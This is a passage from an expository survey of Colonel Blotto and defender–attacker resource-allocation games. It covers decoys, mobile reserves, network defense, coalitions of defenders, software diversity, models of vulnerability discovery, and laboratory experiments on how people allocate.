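In their example, each side has two people and chooses at random among the three ways to divide them between two targets. The attackers send one person to each target, while both guards are at the left one. Attackers who know only the odds expect to be caught 56 percent of the time. If they know the actual allocation but not their own assignments, they expect to be caught 50 percent of the time. If they also know their assignments, the one going left is certain to be caught and the one going right is certain to get through. An attacking team that accepts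 a risk of up to 52 percent would not attack in the first case, but would take the right-hand target in the other two.

Mott and colleagues prove that telling attackers their own assignments, once they know the allocation, can either hurt or help the defender. It hurts if the largest share of attackers the defender could catch is higher than the risk the attackers accept, because some attackers learn that their assignment is safe. Otherwise it helps, because some learn that theirs is dangerous. It always hurts a defender with at least as many guards as there are attackers.

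The effect of publishing the odds is less predictable in this model. When the attackers use the odds to decide whether to attack, von Neumann's theorem no longer applies, and some cases have no equilibrium. It isn't known how these results change with more than two targets.

### What the defender gains from intelligence

Under average budgets and the count objective, a defender who is certain to have more than the attacker gains nothing from knowing the attacker's total, because the defender's equilibrium strategy doesn't depend on it. The information can still help the defender decide how many guards to buy.

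Knowing the attacker's total becomes useful for placing guards if the attacker might be stronger than the defender. Suppose the defender has 20 units and the attacker has either 10 or 40, with equal probability. The formulas of Paarporn and colleagues show that the defender loses 58 percent of its targets on average if it doesn't know which total it faces, and 50 percent if it does. Under a hard budget, the defender can also use the attacker's total to work out whether it has enough units to cover every target.

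Knowing where the attacker will strike helps the defender far more. The next table gives the resource ratio D/A the defender needs to keep 90 percent of targets when one side sees the other's forces before committing its own, calculated with the formulas of Brethouwer and colleagues.

| Share of targets seen in advance | Ratio if the attacker sees the defense | Ratio if the defender sees the attack |
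|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 10 | 1 |

A defender who sees half the attacks coming needs about a third of the resources it would need without warning, provided its forces can reach the targets in time. Warning is especially valuable to a strong defender. If a defender has ten times the attacker's resources, going from seeing no attacks coming to seeing 1 percent of them is worth about as much as adding guards equal to 19 percent of the attacker's force.

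Brethouwer and colleagues advise buying information from the start if seeing everything would cost less than matching the opponent's force, and buying force first if it would cost more. They assume that each additional percentage point of warning costs the same, but in practice the last few are probably much harder to get.

### Decoys

A decoy gives the attacker another place to attack without giving the defender another place to guard. Suppose a defender has n real targets and adds m decoys that the attacker can't tell apart from them. The attacker spreads its force over n + m places, while the defender guards only the real ones. Under the count objective with average budgets, the equilibrium loss becomes

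A/(2D) × n/(n + m).

With ten targets and ten decoys, half of the attacker's force goes to decoys, and the defender loses half as many targets. Doubling the number of guards would have the same effect. Each decoy therefore does as much as D/n units, the average guard on one real target, and is worth buying if it costs less than those units.

In the example where ten targets must all hold and the defender has 50 times the attacker's resources, adding ten decoys also cuts the chance of losing the system from 10 percent to 5 percent.

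An attacker who can see the guards will ignore any place that has none, so the defender must either hide its guards or put convincing imitation guards at the decoys. An attacker who can test a place with little effort before committing its force will also find the decoys. A fake server that looks real from outside but contains nothing may absorb one intrusion, but more servers like it won't absorb many if the attacker can use the first to recognize the rest.

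## Theory: reserves that move and defenders who pool

Suppose an attacker with 10 units can strike any of 100 targets. A defender whose units can't move once the attack begins needs 10 at every target, or 1,000 in all, to be certain of losing nothing. If all its units can reach any target before the fight there is decided, 10 are enough, because they can match the whole attack at one target or split up to match it at several.

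Under the winner-take-all rule with hard budgets, a defender facing an attacker with budget A needs a budget of D = nA to be certain of holding all n targets if none of its forces can move, and D = A if all of them can move in time.

Most real reserves fall between. If each reserve can reach m targets in time, the defender can divide its n targets into groups of m and give each group a reserve of size A. This takes about n/m reserves, with a total size of about nA/m. With 100 targets in groups of 20, the defender needs 5A, which is 50 units here.

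The requirement still grows in proportion to n if m stays the same. Whether m stays the same depends on where the new targets are. If a company opens more warehouses in a city it already guards, the same reserve may be able to reach them all, but warehouses in a new city need a new reserve.

### Delays and false alarms

Suppose the 100 targets lie along a road, one minute's drive apart, and an attack takes 10 minutes to succeed. If the alarm is immediate, a reserve can cover the target where it waits and 10 more in each direction. Each minute of delay in the alarm reduces that range by one target in each direction.

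| Minutes before the alarm | Targets one reserve can reach | Reserves needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 5 |
| 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 100 |

Slower travel has a similar effect. If the drive between targets took two minutes instead of one, a reserve alerted immediately could reach only 11 targets. Delay reduces coverage even more when targets are spread over an area, because the number within reach then grows with the square of the time available for travel. Halving the time left after the alarm cuts that number to about a quarter, so the defender needs about four times as many reserves.

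Feints can also use up the reserve. A feint with real force is a minor problem if the defender can see its size. When the attacker sends four of its ten units to one target, the defender sends four there and keeps six. But a false alarm may take almost no resources, and a defender who can't tell it from a full attack has to answer with a full reserve. To be sure of stopping a real attack hidden among three false alarms in the same group, the defender needs four reserves for that group. If the attacker could do this in any of the five groups, the total reserve needed would rise from 5A to 20A.

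Even a correct response can leave a reserve in a bad position. On the road, a reserve that drives 10 minutes to one end of its group is then 20 minutes from the other end. When responding to one attack, the defender also has to consider where its units will be for the next.

### Moving through a network

Shishika, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game*, model this problem as a game on a network of locations. The attacker places its force first, and the defender then places its own wherever it likes. After that, units can move only one link per turn. Each turn, the defender moves first and the attacker sees the result before moving, which makes this a worst case for the defender. The attacker wins as soon as it has more units than the defender at any location.

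To survive the next turn, the defender needs at least as many units at each location as the attacker could bring there in one move. If all A of the attacker's units are together and can reach d locations, counting their current one if they can stay put, the defender needs at least dA units across those locations. The defender's total must therefore be at least A times the largest number of locations reachable from any one place.

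A defender who is safe this turn may be unable to get its units where they are needed next turn. Guan, Shishika and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation*, solve this by working backward. They begin with every allocation that is safe for one turn. They then discard any from which some attacker move would leave the defender unable to reach another safe allocation, and repeat this for as many turns as the defense must last. If the set stops shrinking before it is empty, the defender can hold out forever. The smallest allocation left for the attacker's best starting position gives the exact resource ratio required.

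In a one-way ring where units may stay put or move forward, that ratio is 2. The defender puts A at the attacker's location and A at the next one. Both groups stay when the attacker stays and move forward when it does, so they continue to cover its location and the one ahead. This works for a ring of any size, so 2A can protect 100 locations, which would take 100A if the defenders couldn't move.

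If units can move both ways around the ring, the attacker can reach three locations each turn and the defender needs 3A. The result is very different for a star, where a hub connects to 99 outer points. An attacker at the hub can reach any of the 100 locations on its next move, so the defender needs 100A, no better than if its units were fixed. (A star did well earlier, when the defender only had to keep the network connected. Here the links are roads that the attacker can use.)

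The attacker gains nothing by splitting its force in this game. Guan and colleagues prove this by having the defender split in the same proportions and assign a team to each part of the attacking force, so a ratio that is enough against one large group is also enough against several small ones.

Adding links can make defense harder or easier. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, five locations form a one-way ring and units must move every turn. The defender needs only 1A because it knows where the attacker will go next. Making one link two-way raises the requirement to 5A. The requirement then falls to 4A if a neighboring link also becomes two-way, or to 3A if units can instead wait at one location. Waiting probably helps because the defender's units otherwise have to move even when they are already where they are needed.

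Guan and colleagues also tried their strategies with small mobile robots. On a network with five locations to protect and two where attackers could appear, the calculated ratio was 4. Eight defending robots held off two attackers, but when the researchers removed one defender, the attackers broke through. The test shows that robots can carry out the strategies, but the attackers had to move at the same speed as the defenders and stay in full view.

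#### When the defender can see only nearby attackers

*Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information* (Chen, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the assumption that the defender sees every attacker. The defender must hold every point on a shortest route through a network, such as a supply road, but sees attackers only within k links of the route. An attacker just off the route can reach at most three neighboring points on it, because otherwise there would be a shorter route.

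The defender divides the route into groups of 2k + 3 points. Each group gets three detachments of size A, which stand on neighboring points and move together. The table shows the ratio that guarantees the defense of a 23-point route on any network.

| How far the defender can see from the route | Ratio D/A needed |
|---|---|
| Only the route itself | 23 |
| 1 link | 15 |
| 2 links | 11 |
| 4 links | 7 |
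| 10 links or more | 3 |

A defender who can see one link beyond the route saves eight times the attacker's resources, and seeing ten links beyond it is as good as seeing the whole network.

These results resemble the n/m rule, but with three times the force in each group. With 100 points on the route and a view of 11 links, Chen and colleagues' formula gives four groups of 25 and a total of 12A, while the n/m rule gives 4A. The totals differ because the attacker moves last in Chen and colleagues' model, so the defender has to cover all three points the attacker might choose. Under the n/m rule, the reserve moves after the attack is known.

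### Placing units early or holding them back

Some defenses must be in place long before an attack. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, give the example of antivirus software, whose protection is well known and rarely changes, unlike intrusion detectors that a defender can keep moving around.

In one model, the defender first places some units at targets, where the attacker can see them. Both sides then place their remaining units at the same time and in secret. To win a target, the attacker has to beat the defender's early and late units combined. The model uses the count objective, the winner-take-all rule and average budgets for the units placed in the second stage. The defender does best to divide its early units in proportion to the targets' values.

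When the defender has two units and the attacker has one, the defender holds 75 percent of the total value if both units are uncommitted, about 73 percent if one is uncommitted and the other pre-placed, and 50 percent if both are pre-placed. These shares match those in the earlier example of a partly public defense.

Pre-placed units do worse on their own because the attacker can see them and send just enough to win. When the defender also has uncommitted units, an attack that barely beats the pre-placed ones will fail if any of the others arrive. The pre-placed units still help because they rule out smaller attacks and the uncommitted units add to them, so a half-and-half defense does almost as well as a fully uncommitted one.

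The next table uses the theorem to compare defenses made up entirely of one kind, again against an attacker with one unit.

| Uncommitted units | Share of value held | Pre-placed units needed for the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 4 |
| 5 | 90% | 10 |

A defender at least as strong as the attacker needs exactly twice as many pre-placed units as uncommitted ones to do equally well. For a weaker defender the ratio is higher, and *Strategic investments in multi-stage General Lotto games* (2022) finds that it has no upper limit. If the defender has only pre-placed units, and less than one of them, the attacker can beat it at every target. A small uncommitted force can still hold some targets because the attacker doesn't know where it will be.

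A defender can gain by buying some pre-placed units even when they cost half as much as uncommitted ones. Suppose uncommitted units cost 1 each, pre-placed units cost 0.5, and the defender has 2 to spend. It can hold 75 percent of the value with two uncommitted units or with four pre-placed ones. With one uncommitted unit and two pre-placed ones, it holds 81 percent.

The defender in this model places the uncommitted units without knowing where the attack will come and can't move them afterward, so they are not a mobile reserve. The theorem therefore measures only what the defender gains by committing late and in secret. Any benefit from responding to the attack is additional.

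### When targets have different owners

In the games so far, one defender controls all the resources. But banks, hospitals and utilities usually pay for their own security, and a guard who works for one of them may not be able to help another.

Suppose ten owners each have ten targets, and all 100 are close enough for one reserve to reach. If the owners share a reserve, it must be of size A for them to be certain of losing nothing. If they can't share, each needs its own reserve of size A, for a total of 10A, because any one of them could face the whole attack.

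Separate budgets can also hurt defenders when units can't move. Paarporn and Marden describe a game in which two defenders face the same attacker, each with its own targets and resources. The attacker openly divides its force between them, and each defender then plays an ordinary General Lotto game against its part of that force. Suppose the defenders have 15 and 5 units, the attacker has 10, and each defender's targets have the same total value.

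| Units held by the two owners | First owner's loss | Second owner's loss | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 5 | 4.5% | 71% | 38% |
| 11 and 9 | 0.2% | 55% | 27.5% |
| One pool of 20 | | | 25% |

When one owner has 15 units and the other has 5, the attacker sends about 8.7 of its 10 units against the weaker owner. Pooling reduces the overall loss from 38 to 25 percent, because the owners can then divide their combined units in proportion to the value of the targets. If each owner's units were already in proportion to the value of its targets, pooling wouldn't reduce the overall loss in this game unless the units could also move.

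#### Gifts that help the giver

In the second row of the table, the first owner has given four of its guards to the second, and both owners lose less than before. The gift makes the second owner's targets harder to take, so the attacker does best by sending almost all of its units there. The second owner still does better because it has nearly twice as many guards. The first owner gains more from the weaker attack on its own targets than it loses by giving up the guards.

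Paarporn and Marden report that such gifts are possible across a range of budgets and values, though not in every case. The gift works only if the attacker knows about it. In *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, a 2024 paper on the same kind of alliance, the attacker sees any transfer before it divides its budget. If the first owner gave its four units in secret and the attacker divided its force as before, the first owner's loss would rise from 4.5 to about 6 percent.

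The units also have to be useful to their new owner. If half of the four units were lost in the transfer, perhaps because the guards didn't know the new site, the first owner would lose 5.6 percent by giving them up.

Defenders can also transfer targets to each other. Shah (2023), in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, finds that in almost all cases, some combined transfer of targets and resources helps both defenders. For example, a small utility might give a larger one a substation and some of the money for guarding it.

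#### Giving something up to the attacker

A defender who can't reach an agreement with the other defender may still be able to change where the attacker goes. Paarporn and Marden compare two ways of doing this alone and find that giving up some targets to the attacker sometimes helps, while publicly throwing away some of one's own resources never does.

Suppose the first owner has 10 units and targets worth 10, the second has 20 units and targets worth 60, and the attacker has 40 units. The first owner keeps targets worth 7.3 on average. If it openly surrenders targets worth 2, the attacker sends less force against the rest, and the owner keeps an average of 7.5 of the remaining 8.

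But the second owner then faces a larger attack, and the value it keeps falls from 17.3 to 15.5. The two owners together are worse off, so a single defender who owned all the targets would have no reason to make the concession, even though it can be sensible for one owner.

#### When everyone depends on every owner

Under the weakest-link objective, all the owners lose if any target falls, so one owner can't gain by diverting the attack to another. This removes one reason to overspend on defense but creates reasons to underspend.

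Suppose ten owners each guard one part of a shared system, the attacker has 10 units, and the units can't move. Each owner needs 10 guards to make its part safe. If a failure would cost every owner as much as 50 guards, each has good reason to pay for its 10 if the other nine do the same. But if they expect one owner to leave its part open, the others would be wasting their money on guards. Both full protection and no protection are therefore stable, and the owners may end up with no protection because they don't trust each other.

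The owners can also have unequal stakes. An owner who would lose only the equivalent of 5 guards in a failure won't pay for 10, even if everyone else is fully protected. The other nine would then lose a total of 450 because 10 guards are missing, so they should be willing to pay for those guards themselves.

Free-riding then becomes a problem, since each of the nine gets the same protection whoever pays and would prefer the others to pay. A shared reserve has the same problem. Suppose a system failure would cost each of ten owners 10, and each unit added to the reserve costs 1 and cuts the chance of failure by 5 percentage points. Each unit saves the owners 5 in total but only 0.5 each, so no owner would buy one alone. The owners could solve this by agreeing to pay 0.1 each for every unit, but only if they can ensure everyone pays.

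## Theory: one defense or one exploit that reaches many targets

Most of the earlier games assume that a guard at one target does nothing for the others. Software is often different, because a company that has a patch can protect a thousand machines for little more than the cost of protecting one. But an attacker who finds a flaw in a program may be able to break into every machine that runs it.

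### Buying defense for every target at once

Kovenock and Roberson call a shared defense an "infrastructure investment." One investment puts the same force on every target, as a military command center might for every battlefield it serves. They trace the idea to a 2001 model by Lizzeri and Persico, in which political parties choose between paying particular voters and providing a public good for everyone.

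In their version, the defender can pay C to put I units on each of n targets, which is cheaper than buying the nI units separately. Both sides can also buy units for individual targets at a cost of 1 each, and the attacker can buy force only this way. Each target is worth v to both sides, where v is greater than I. The larger force at a target wins it, with ties going to the defender. Neither side has a fixed budget.

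In equilibrium, the defender buys the shared defense with probability 1 − C/(nv). Suppose there are ten targets worth 10 each, and the shared defense puts four units on every target for a total of 10, instead of the 40 they would cost separately. The two sides then draw independently from these plans:

| Chance | Defender's force at every target | Attacker's force at every target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Between 0 and 1, without the shared defense | Between 0 and 1 |
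| 30% | 4, from the shared defense alone | None |
| 60% | Between 4 and 10, from the shared defense and extra units | Between 4 and 10 |

In general, these chances are C/(nv), (I − C/n)/v and (v − I)/v.

The defender never puts between one and four units on every target, because the shared defense provides four units on each for less money. The attacker therefore has no reason to send between one and four units either. One unit already beats a defender without the shared defense, and beating a defender who has it takes more than four.

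Without the shared defense, each side would spend 50 on average, win half the targets and make no profit. With it, the defender spends 27.5 and loses 42.5 percent of the targets, for a net gain of 30. The attacker still breaks even, but its spending falls to 42.5.

In this equilibrium each side puts the same force on every target, so the attacker takes either all ten or none. The count objective depends only on the average number of targets taken. A defender who could survive losing four targets but not ten might still prefer a less efficient defense that fails in fewer places at once.

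### When the attacker can share too

In *Special versus General Protection and Attack of Two Assets*, Hausken (2019) lets the attacker and the defender each choose between "special" efforts, which work on one asset, and a "general" effort, which works on both. At a bank, guards who protect both the cash and the staff are a general defense. Poisoned food is a special attack on people, while dynamite may work against several kinds of asset.

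A side uses only general effort if general effort costs no more per unit than the cheaper special effort. It uses no general effort if general effort costs at least as much per unit as the two special efforts together. Between those prices, a side may combine general effort with extra effort on the asset that is cheaper to protect or attack.

The next table applies Hausken's formulas to two assets worth 100 each, under the lottery rule. Every unit of effort costs 1, whether it works on one asset or both.

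| Who can use a general effort | Share of value lost | Defender's spending | Attacker's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Defender only | 33% | 44 | 44 |
| Attacker only | 67% | 44 | 44 |
| Both sides | 50% | 50 | 50 |

When both sides can use a general effort, protection and attack both double at each asset, so the result is the same as when neither side can.

The advantage of being the only side that can use a general effort grows with the number of assets. If only the defender can use one, then by the same reasoning the defender loses 1/(n + 1) of the total with n equal assets, or about 0.1 percent with 1,000 assets. If only the attacker can, the defender loses about 99.9 percent.

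### Counting kinds of software instead of machines

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines running ten kinds of software, with 100 machines of each kind. A shared defense protects all 100 machines of one kind, and a shared exploit attacks all 100. The table gives the resource ratio D/A that the company needs, calculated with the earlier formulas for average budgets and the winner-take-all rule.

| Who can reach all 100 machines of a kind at once | Ratio to keep 90% of machines on average | Ratio for a 90% chance of keeping every machine |
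|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 5 | 5,000 |
| Defender only | 0.05 | 50 |
| Attacker only | 500 | 5,000 |
| Both sides | 5 | 50 |

If every machine must hold, a shared defense reduces the effective number of targets from 1,000 to ten. A shared exploit doesn't raise the requirement, because the attacker needs only one machine anyway. The company could add another 100,000 machines without needing a higher ratio if they ran the same ten kinds of software and patching them cost nothing extra.

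Under the count objective, sharing cancels out when both sides do it. The game then has ten large targets instead of 1,000 small ones, and the required ratio does not depend on the number of targets.

But the losses come in larger groups. At a ratio of 2, the company loses 250 machines on average in both cases. If each machine is an independent contest, the company usually loses between about 220 and 280. If each kind of software is an independent contest, the company has a 6 percent chance of losing nothing and an 8 percent chance of losing 500 machines or more.

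### A barrier around everything

A defender can also protect all its targets with a single barrier. Levitin and Hausken (2012) study this "overarching" protection in *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks*. The attacker must first break through the barrier. To disable the system, it must then destroy every element if the elements back each other up, or just one if the system needs them all.

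Hausken distinguishes general protection, which strengthens the defense of each asset, from a barrier, which creates another contest that the attacker has to win. His examples of barriers include border security and immunization.

In the earlier lottery-rule example, a defender with 90 units must hold all ten targets against an attacker with 10. The table shows the attacker's best chance of success if the defender can put some of its units on a barrier. It assumes that both sides fix their plans in advance and spread the units they use inside the barrier evenly.

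| Defender's units | Attacker must divide its force | Attacker can use its whole force twice |
|---|---|---|
| All at the targets | 65% | 65% |
| Half on the barrier, half at the targets | 7% | 16% |
| All on the barrier | 10% | 10% |

Two layers work best if the attacker uses up force getting through the barrier. If the attacker's whole force survives, the defender does better to put everything into the barrier. Burglars who climb a fence still have all their tools inside, but an intruder who has to use a rare software exploit to enter a network may need a different one for the next system.

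A barrier can greatly reduce the effect of adding targets. A defender who puts nine times the attacker's resources into the barrier has a 90 percent chance of keeping everything, however many targets are inside. Without a barrier, the same chance would require about 9.5 times the attacker's resources for each target. But enclosing more targets may require a longer barrier, which may cost more. If sites are spread evenly over a square area, four times as many sites at the same spacing need a fence twice as long.

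### Standardizing or diversifying

Security specialists have debated for decades whether a company should run one kind of software or several. In 2003, some of them, including Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier, warned that Microsoft's dominance had left much of the world's computing open to the same attacks. They wanted more diversity, so that a single flaw would affect fewer machines. The main argument for standardizing is that a company can concentrate its staff and testing on one product instead of dividing them among several.

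Suppose the company has 90 units for finding and fixing flaws, the attacker has 10 for finding and exploiting them, and the lottery rule decides who controls each kind of software. With ten kinds of software, the company divides its units evenly among them. The table shows the result when the attacker chooses the best plan for each aim.

| Attacker's aim | One kind of software | Ten kinds of software |
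|---|---|---|
| As many machines as possible | 100 on average | 100 on average |
| At least one machine | 10% chance | 65% chance |
| At least half the machines | 10% chance | 0.2% chance |
| Every machine | 10% chance | One chance in 10 billion |

Diversity makes a total shutdown much less likely but makes it easier for an attacker to get into at least one machine. A company mainly worried about an outage should therefore prefer ten kinds, while a company that stores the same secret on every machine should prefer a single kind.

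Diversity also helps less if the machines can't replace each other. If every customer order has to pass through one machine of each kind, an attacker can stop all orders by taking any one kind, so the company has ten weak points instead of one.

The ten kinds also have to differ in the parts an attacker could exploit. Products from ten vendors may all contain the same code library, and a flaw in it could affect all ten. The company would then pay to maintain ten products and still risk losing all its machines at once.

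### Searching for the same flaws

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws in the same software. In their model, an attacker gains a "zero-day" when it finds a flaw that the defender hasn't found. A flaw that both find counts as fixed.

Let N be the number of flaws in the software. The attacker has enough resources to find A of them, and the defender has enough to find D. Each side finds a random set, independent of the other's. The attacker's average number of zero-days is

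min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

The attacker finds A of the N flaws and the defender finds D, so the defender has missed each flaw the attacker finds with probability (N − D)/N. The table shows the results for ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column comes from counting the possible overlaps between the attacker's set of flaws and the defender's.

| Flaws each side finds | Average number of zero-days | Chance of at least one zero-day |
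|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more zero-days. Once the defender has found half the flaws, further searching by both sides reduces the average number of zero-days. But if the attacker needs only one, the defender gains little until it has found nearly every flaw. Even when each side finds nine of the ten flaws, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding the one the defender missed.

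Doubling both budgets can help either side here, whereas it changes nothing in the usual Blotto game. If there are 1,000 flaws and the defender finds ten times as many as the attacker, the attacker averages 9 zero-days (flaws that only the attacker has found) when the defender finds 100 flaws, 25 when the defender finds 500, and 9 again when the defender finds 900.

The number of flaws also matters more than the number of machines. If an attacker can find ten flaws, a defender has to find 90 out of 100, or 900 out of 1,000, to keep the average number of zero-days down to one. The defender therefore needs 9 times the attacker's resources in the first case and 90 times in the second, whether the software runs on a hundred machines or a million.

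#### Where the same pattern appears

Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in ground invasions, where only so many troops can fight effectively in one place. In their example, a front has ten points, each side can use at most one unit of force at a point, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. With three units on each side, 1.2 units of the attacker's force get through. With five on each side, none get through, because the defender can put half a unit at every point. Five units can therefore stop an attacker of any size, which is impossible in a Blotto game without a limit on concentration.

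Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect larger numbers of missiles and interceptors to eventually favor the defender. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. If all of those hit, the ship takes an average of 2.5 hits from ten missiles and 25 from a hundred. Larger numbers could eventually help the defender if it could block every path to the ship, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, partly because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

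### Where the flaw model can fail

AI systems now find and help fix software flaws, but whether more searching helps defenders depends on how many flaws remain. If there are 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the defender will find only about one of the attacker's 100. Eric Rescorla argued similarly in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the most sophisticated study of the question, published by RAND in 2017, supports him but isn't conclusive.

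The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 10 are the same, then the first team found a quarter of the second team's flaws. Its 50 are therefore probably about a quarter of the total, which would be about 200. This works only if the searches are independent. Two teams using similar tools may find many of the same flaws and wrongly conclude that few are left.

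The last flaws may also be much harder to find. Suppose each unit of searching turns up a random flaw, which the searcher may already have found. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, each side needs about 44 units to reduce the average number of zero-days to 0.1, whereas in the original model ten units each eliminate zero-days completely. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that diminishing returns don't remove the basic pattern but can greatly delay the point at which defenders become safe.

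#### New code and slow patching

Software changes while people search it for flaws. If each month's new code adds ten flaws and the defender finds half of those present, the number left after each month's search settles at ten. If the defender finds 90 percent, about one remains. A defender can therefore find most of the flaws each month and still never eliminate them all. Searching new code before release would help, since attackers would see only the flaws that the developer missed.

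Finding a flaw doesn't fix it on every machine, either. If 800 of 1,000 machines install a patch within a week, an attacker can still study the patch, work out the flaw and attack the other 200. The patch is a large improvement under the count objective, but it doesn't help a defender who must protect every machine.

Some flaws can't be fixed, such as those in old industrial equipment whose manufacturer has closed, and the defender may only be able to watch for attacks on them. Suppose there are ten such flaws and the defender can watch three. If each side has found three, the attacker knows an average of 2.1 unwatched flaws. If both sides have found all ten, the attacker knows seven. More searching by both sides then helps the attacker, even when the defender finds every flaw.

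Flaws in human judgment may be even harder to fix. A company can use one filter to screen every employee's email for forged messages, but an attacker with a copy of the filter can keep revising a message until it gets through, then send it to everyone. A better filter could help the attacker write more convincing forgeries. The company may do better with a check the attacker can't imitate, such as calling the supposed sender on a known number.

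#### Unequal tools and shared discoveries

The attacker and defender may have different tools. When each finds five of ten flaws, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days on average. A new tool that doubles the number of flaws found raises that average to five if only the attacker has it, and lowers it to zero if only the defender does. Even a short period of exclusive access could help a defender a great deal, provided it also had time to fix the flaws it found.

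If both sides use the same tool, they may find the same flaws. If both find the same five, the attacker has no zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated searching could help defenders because the flaws found by highly optimized tools may overlap more than those found by human searchers. An attacker would then have good reason to develop a private tool that searches differently.

Their model also treats everyone who wants flaws fixed as a single defender. If ten companies each find one of ten flaws at random and report it to the developer, they find about 6.5 different flaws on average, and every user can benefit from the fixes. If each company instead fixes the flaw only in its own copy, without reporting it, it remains exposed to the other nine.

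## Experiments: how people and AI agents allocate

In the equilibria of the earlier games, a defender must randomize over many targets at once, which few people have practiced. To see how close untrained players come to equilibrium play, economists have given students tokens to divide among a row of boxes and paid them small amounts for winning.

### Unequal budgets when each target counts

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, recruited 128 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each pair, one player had 200 tokens and the other had 120, and both divided them among eight boxes without seeing the other's choice. Each box won earned the same amount of money. The students kept the same role for 15 rounds under the winner-take-all rule, with ties going to the stronger player, and 15 under the lottery rule. After each round they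 saw how the opponent had divided their tokens.

| | Winner-take-all | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium plan, stronger player | A random amount from 0 to 50 in each box | 25 in each box |
| Equilibrium plan, weaker player | Nothing in a box 40% of the time, otherwise a random amount from 0 to 50 | 15 in each box |
| Stronger player's share of boxes, predicted | 70% | 62.5% |
| Stronger player's share of boxes, actual | 71% | 64% |

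The results closely matched the predictions under both rules, and removing luck helped the stronger side by about as much as predicted. Under the winner-take-all rule, the weaker players often left some boxes empty and competed for the rest, while the stronger players usually put something in every box. Although the students were new to the game, only 0.5 percent of allocations were above 50 tokens, the most that either side should ever put in one box. Chowdhury and colleagues note that Avrahami and Kareev (2009) had independently found weaker players abandoning targets in a similar game.

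The amounts were less random than in equilibrium. Players chose very low or moderately high amounts too often, and the stronger players' amounts in a given box had a standard deviation of 11 to 12.5 tokens, instead of about 14.

The best plan under the lottery rule is an even split, but the students had surprising trouble settling on it. The stronger players chose their equilibrium amount, 25 tokens, 45 percent of the time in the first five rounds and 43 percent in the last five. The weaker players' use of theirs, 15 tokens, rose only from 34 to 37 percent. Allocations did become less scattered over time, and players with uneven allocations earned less. But learning is hard under this rule because chance can make a good allocation lose a box or a bad one win it.

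The close match in average results is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because a player can get the predicted average with a plan that is easy to exploit. Against a stronger player who randomizes correctly, a weaker player who puts 15 tokens in every box wins 30 percent of the boxes, the same as with the equilibrium plan. But a stronger player who noticed this habit could win every box by putting 25 tokens in each.

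### Habits that an opponent could exploit

In half of the sessions, Chowdhury and colleagues gave each player a new, randomly chosen opponent every round. In the other half, players kept the same opponent throughout. The table shows how often players under the winner-take-all rule put exactly the same amount in a box as in the round before.

| | New opponent each round | Same opponent throughout |
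|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 52% | 18% |
| Weaker players | 36% | 24% |

Players who faced changing opponents also tended to put more into a box they had just won. This "hot box" effect disappeared when the opponent stayed the same.

Repeating the same amounts did not hurt players who faced strangers. The most successful of the stronger players in those sessions repeated 77 of a possible 112 amounts. In the sessions with a fixed opponent, the most successful stronger player repeated only 24, and players there earned more if they changed the amounts in each box from round to round.

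A patient attacker could do much more damage than the students did. Suppose the defender, who is the stronger player, spread its last eight amounts evenly between 0 and 50. An attacker with 120 tokens can slightly exceed the six lowest amounts, and wins six boxes if the defender repeats them all. If the defender repeats each amount 52 percent of the time and otherwise draws a new one at random, the attacker wins about 4.3 boxes on average, compared with 2.4 against an unpredictable defense. With 18 percent repetition, the attacker still wins about 3.

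The students didn't exploit each other nearly this well. The stronger players won 70 percent of the boxes against changing opponents and 71 percent against a fixed one. For a real defender, the danger depends on whether attackers can watch over time. A guard roster that repeats every week may be safe from burglars passing through, but not from a gang that has watched the building for a month.

#### The pull of position

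The students put more tokens in some boxes than in others, although all the boxes were worth the same. Under the winner-take-all rule, the stronger players put an average of 26.1 tokens in each of the four boxes on the left and 23.9 in each of the four on the right. The last box received only 22.3 from the stronger players and 12 from the weaker ones.

Chowdhury and colleagues considered whether people who write from left to right see the left-hand boxes as more prominent, but the students' languages didn't explain the difference. It may have arisen because the computer placed the cursor in the first box at the start of every round.

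This bias would hurt a defender less than repetition would. If the amount in each box varied randomly around the stronger players' average for that box, an opponent who knew this could win about 2.6 boxes instead of 2.4 by putting all 120 tokens into the last three. The bias could matter more with a long list of targets, if whoever allocates the guards starts at the top and has few left for the bottom.

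The weaker players exploited their opponents' bias toward round numbers. They were more likely to allocate half tokens, which the rules allowed. An allocation of 20.5 beats an opponent's 20, while an allocation of 20 would tie and so lose the box.

### When the defender must hold every target

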